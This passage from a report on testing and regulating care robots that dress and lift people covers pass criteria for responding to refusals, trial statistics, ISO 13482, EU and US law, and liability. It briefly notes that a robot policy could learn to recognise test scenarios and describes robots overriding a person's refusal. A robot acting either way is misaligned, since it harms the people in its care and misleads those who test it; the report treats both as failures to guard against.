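| Peak force in each region of the body | Never above the limit a clinician has set, even while the robot is stopping or letting go |
| Time from refusal until the robot stops pulling harder | 0.5 seconds after a pull, 1 second after a word or gesture |
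| Time from refusal to release | 5 seconds for a sleeve; for a lift, the time set for the safe exit from that phase |
| Refusals overridden | None in at least 300 staged refusals |
| Attempts after a refusal | None until someone has asked the person again and the person has agreed |
| Willing people dressed | At least 80% |

Small differences in definition can change the test results. Reaction time should be measured from when the observers see the refusal, because otherwise a robot that took ten seconds to detect it could still score well. The person should count as released when they can pull their arm out against less than 2 N of resistance. A refusal counts as overridden if the robot continues the routine beyond the time limit or resumes it without fresh agreement, but not if the robot is only completing a safe exit.

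Testers should report the slowest release as well as the average. If a robot lets go within 1 second in 99 trials but takes a minute in the hundredth, the average is under 1.6 seconds. They should also report each kind of refusal separately. Suppose 270 of 300 staged refusals are strong pulls and 30 are a quiet "no". A robot that responded correctly to every pull but ignored every quiet "no" would still be correct 90% of the time.

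The developer shouldn't see all the test scenarios in advance, since a policy could learn to recognise them. The robot should repeat the tests after any update to its policy or planner, because a version better at dressing people may also override more refusals.

### Who takes part in present studies

The study by Hao and colleagues is among the more demanding tests of robotic dressing, but it had a different purpose. Its 12 volunteers were aged 21 to 39 and copied six of the seven arm movements from a video. In earlier sessions to collect training data, the researchers asked people to move more slowly than they naturally would. Most of those volunteers, all in their twenties, still had tired arms by the end, and an 85-year-old could hardly complete the same programme.

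The researchers don't report how often participants asked to stop or how often the force passed the 18 N threshold. These would be two of the most important results of a safety test. The researchers also told volunteers in the training sessions that trials with operational problems would be repeated. Repeating trials is normal when collecting training data, but a safety test has to keep the trials with problems, because a fault may be what hurts someone.

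Recruiting older people does not by itself solve the problem. *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (Leven, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 people aged 68 to 88 who walked along a hospital corridor with a robot. All were healthy, with no frailty or cognitive impairment. The robot asked them to hold its wrist, link arms with it or rest a forearm on its arm, and they made the contact themselves. An experimenter walking about two metres behind steered the robot by remote control.

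Most participants in the study felt safe, and they most liked resting a forearm on the robot. The highest force was about 20 N, but this was calculated from averages over each period of contact, so brief peaks could have been higher. The study is good evidence that healthy older people can be comfortable with gentle contact they start themselves, but it doesn't show how a frail person would react to a robot that takes hold of their sleeve.

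The results for linking arms are useful for designing tests because a questionnaire alone would have missed much of the participants' reluctance. They rated linking arms lowest, but their average discomfort score was still only 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. In practice, they kept towards the far end of the distance that the position allowed, and many only pretended to make contact.

Two of the measurements would also be too unreliable for the pass criteria. The robot estimated force from its joint torques, but the median reading was 1.2 N even when nobody was touching it, so this method could not reliably check a 2 N limit. Software for recognising facial expressions mislabelled so many images that the researchers discarded the results. They blame uneven lighting, the distance to the cameras and the participants' habit of looking down.

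Leven and colleagues also describe an earlier nursing home study by Piezzo and Suzuki in which residents could choose whether to touch a walking robot. Only one of the four did. The sample is tiny, but a study that includes only people who have agreed to be touched leaves out people like the other three.

### What a trial without injuries can prove

Suppose that none of the 168 trials of Hao and colleagues' new policy injured anyone. (The paper gives no injury figures.) If every trial is independent and carries the same probability p of an injury, the chance of seeing no injuries is (1 − p)¹⁶⁸. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

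(1 − p)¹⁶⁸ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.018

An injury rate as high as about 1.8% would therefore still be consistent with the trials. For someone the robot dresses twice a day, or 730 times a year, that is about 13 injuries a year. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but 168 trials are too few to show that.

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation. The same rule gives the number of trials needed to rule out a particular rate.

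| Injury rate to rule out | Independent trials needed, all without injury |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 dressings | about 300 |
| Once a year for someone dressed twice a day | about 2,200 |
| Once in ten years for the same person | about 22,000 |

The 168 trials were not independent, because each of the 12 volunteers took part in 14. People differ in their skin, joints and habits, so a second trial with the same person adds less information than a trial with someone new. Statisticians often correct for this with the formula

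effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of trials, m is the number per person, and ρ (rho) measures how similar one person's trials are, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.2, the 168 trials are worth about 47, and the possible injury rate rises to about 6%, or 45 injuries a year. If injury depended entirely on the person, the study would amount to 12 trials and could not rule out that the robot injures 22% of people. Even these figures apply only to people like the volunteers.

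The same arithmetic applies to refusals. If a robot overrides none of 300 staged refusals, the test rules out a rate above about 1%. But if the 300 are split evenly among five kinds of refusal, the limit for any one kind is about 5%. To establish the 1% limit for a quiet "no", a developer needs about 300 examples of it, preferably from many different people.

No trial before sale is likely to be large enough to rule out rare injuries. A care home with 30 residents would reach 2,200 dressings in about five weeks, although these would not be independent because the same people would be dressed repeatedly. Manufacturers should therefore keep counting injuries and overridden refusals once the robot is in use, and agree in advance on the number at which they would withdraw it.

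### The international standard for service robots

The main international standard is ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, of which ISO lists three kinds: mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people. ISO (2014) excludes robots that are medical devices. BSI, the British standards body, says in its consumer guide that the standard does not cover ethical issues. Manufacturers must still assess hazards, and the guide's list of hazards includes incorrect autonomous decisions and actions. A manufacturer could treat dressing someone against their will as such a decision, but would miss it if the risk assessment considered only collisions and falls.

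ISO's catalogue entry for the replacement of ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, still listed it as a final draft in the approval phase in mid-June 2026. A webinar page from the testing company Intertek, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, already uses the name "EN ISO 13482:2026", but this doesn't prove that the new edition has been published. Manufacturers should check the catalogue before they cite either edition.

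An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), shows what the new edition is likely to cover, although details may have changed. It again excludes medical devices. It also drops the clauses on robots that carry people, leaving no requirements for transporting them. A robot that moves someone from bed to chair could therefore meet the standard without meeting any specific rules for carrying the person, the most dangerous part of its work. A separate standard, ISO 10535, covers hoists, but a humanoid that lifts people in its arms does not fit easily into that category.

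The draft has clauses on physical contact, mental stress, autonomous decisions, stopping, restarting and force control. No clause heading mentions refusal or consent. One clause covers joint injuries from assistance that exceeds a person's range of motion, but it is in the chapter on wearable robots. A dressing robot isn't wearable, but it can overstretch a shoulder in much the same way. According to the draft, some of the older safety data it refers to may not suit elderly people or children.

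IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports criticism from Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea. Lee objects that the update covers hazards and risk assessment but sets no limits, test methods or enforcement for the complexities of working with people. The 2024 draft contains example tests for braking distance and for robots that use lifts, but it has no comparable annex for a person who pulls away.

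ISO 13482 is a standard for limiting injury. It may lead a careful manufacturer to consider that a person might refuse care, but it doesn't appear to require the robot to respond when they do.

Many humanoids have to keep balancing, so if their power fails, they fall over, possibly while holding someone. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (February 2026) describes a new standard for these robots, ISO 25785-1, which ISO aims to publish around May 2028. It covers industrial robots, so it would not apply to a humanoid carer. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* is a plan for common rules for industrial and service robots, including service robots used by people of any age or ability. It was still a working draft in April 2026.

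Standards also take time to influence research. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety and paid less attention to standards and ethics. A developer could therefore follow the usual research practice and never test how a robot responds when a person refuses care.

### European Union law

Standards are normally voluntary, but they can carry legal weight under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), the European version of the draft, explains that once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a product made to that standard meets the corresponding legal requirements. If the standard doesn't cover refusal, following it is no evidence that the robot handles refusal well.

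The Regulation itself comes closer to addressing resistance. Under its ergonomic requirements, certain autonomous machines must respond to people adequately and appropriately, for example with words, gestures or body movements, and must communicate their planned actions to operators. Manufacturers must also consider the psychological stress that contact with a machine may cause. An inspector could reasonably decide that a robot that pulls harder when a person says "no" is not responding adequately. But the Regulation doesn't explicitly require the robot to stop and, as Haklidir points out, doesn't require it to verify that people have consented to what it is doing.

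The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. A care robot's AI could qualify if it performs a safety function in a product that needs approval from an outside body. A supervisor must then be able to understand the system's limits, override it and bring it to a safe halt. The organisation using the robot chooses the supervisor and must ensure they have the necessary training and authority. These duties let the supervising carer stop the robot, but they don't give the person receiving care the same control or require the robot to stop when that person pulls away.

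The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2027 as the date when its rules for high-risk AI in regulated products would start to apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers need to confirm which date is in force and how the Act and the Machinery Regulation apply together.

The AI Act already bans AI systems that exploit a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025 and could cover a robot that repeatedly pressures someone with dementia until they give in. Persuading someone once to wear a cardigan they don't want would probably not amount to significant harm.

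### When a care robot is a medical device

Whether a care robot counts as a medical device in the EU depends mainly on the purpose its manufacturer gives it. The Medical Device Regulation covers products meant to treat or alleviate disease or to compensate for an injury or disability. A feeding arm sold to people with paralysed arms could therefore be a medical device, while a similar arm sold as a general household helper might not be. The regulation still applies if the manufacturer avoids the word "medical" but its instructions and advertising describe a medical purpose.

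American law uses a similar test of intended use. The FDA regulates patient lifts as medical devices. It also has a category of "daily activity assist devices", which includes dressing, eating and transfer aids for medical purposes. These are mostly simple products that can be sold without prior review. A robot that autonomously put a sleeve on someone might lose that exemption, because it works in a fundamentally different way from a dressing stick.

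A care robot classed as a medical device must meet stricter demands for evidence, and ISO 13482 no longer applies to it. Other standards apply instead, including IEC 80601-2-78 for robots that help patients with impaired movement. The general device rules in both places require manufacturers to control risks to patients, but neither set explicitly requires a robot to stop when a patient refuses.

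European law protects the right to refuse while researchers are testing a medical device. If a participant lacks legal capacity but can form an opinion and assess the information about the study, the investigator must respect their explicit wish to refuse or leave. The finished robot may give the same person no equivalent protection. Manufacturers could partly close this gap by keeping the trial's stop rules in the product they sell.

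### Japan and China

Japan's JIS B 8445 and China's GB/T 36530 are national standards based on ISO 13482:2014. The "T" marks the Chinese standard as recommended. Like the ISO standard, both emphasize limiting injury and are weak on cases where a robot gently overrides someone. A certificate under either is useful evidence about hazards such as collisions and electrical faults, but a care home should still ask for separate test results on how the robot responds when a person refuses.

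Buyers can require these tests before the standards change. According to ZDNet Korea, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at an American automation association, explained that standards are not laws, but companies have to follow them when customers or regulators ask for certification. A care-home group could put the pass criteria in its purchase contract and ask an independent laboratory to run the tests. A few large buyers might change robots sooner than a new edition of ISO 13482 would.

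### Liability

If a robot injures someone by continuing to pull after they refuse, more than one party may be liable. The manufacturer is the obvious party to consider first if the robot kept moving after a clear "no" or could not let go. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and AI as well as hardware, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

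The robot's log could be the decisive evidence in such a case. Under the directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and may presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. Haklidir notes that the idea of a defect fits poorly when harm builds up as several robots pass work to one another, without any single malfunction. The directive also applies only after harm has occurred. It covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so a woman whom a robot dressed against her will would probably have no claim under it if she suffered no lasting effects. She might still have a claim under the ordinary law on unwanted touching.

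The care provider may be liable in negligence if it used the robot on people the manufacturer had not approved it for, ignored earlier reports of bruising, or left too few staff to answer the robot's calls. In many countries, an employer is also liable for careless acts by staff in the course of their work. A contract that promises "human supervision" gives the provider little protection if one carer has to watch four rooms.

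The supervising carer could be at fault for overriding a stop without good reason or walking away during a lift. But it would be unfair to blame a carer for an injury that happened too fast for anyone to prevent in the moment. The people who designed the robot and those who chose to use it are responsible for preventing such injuries.
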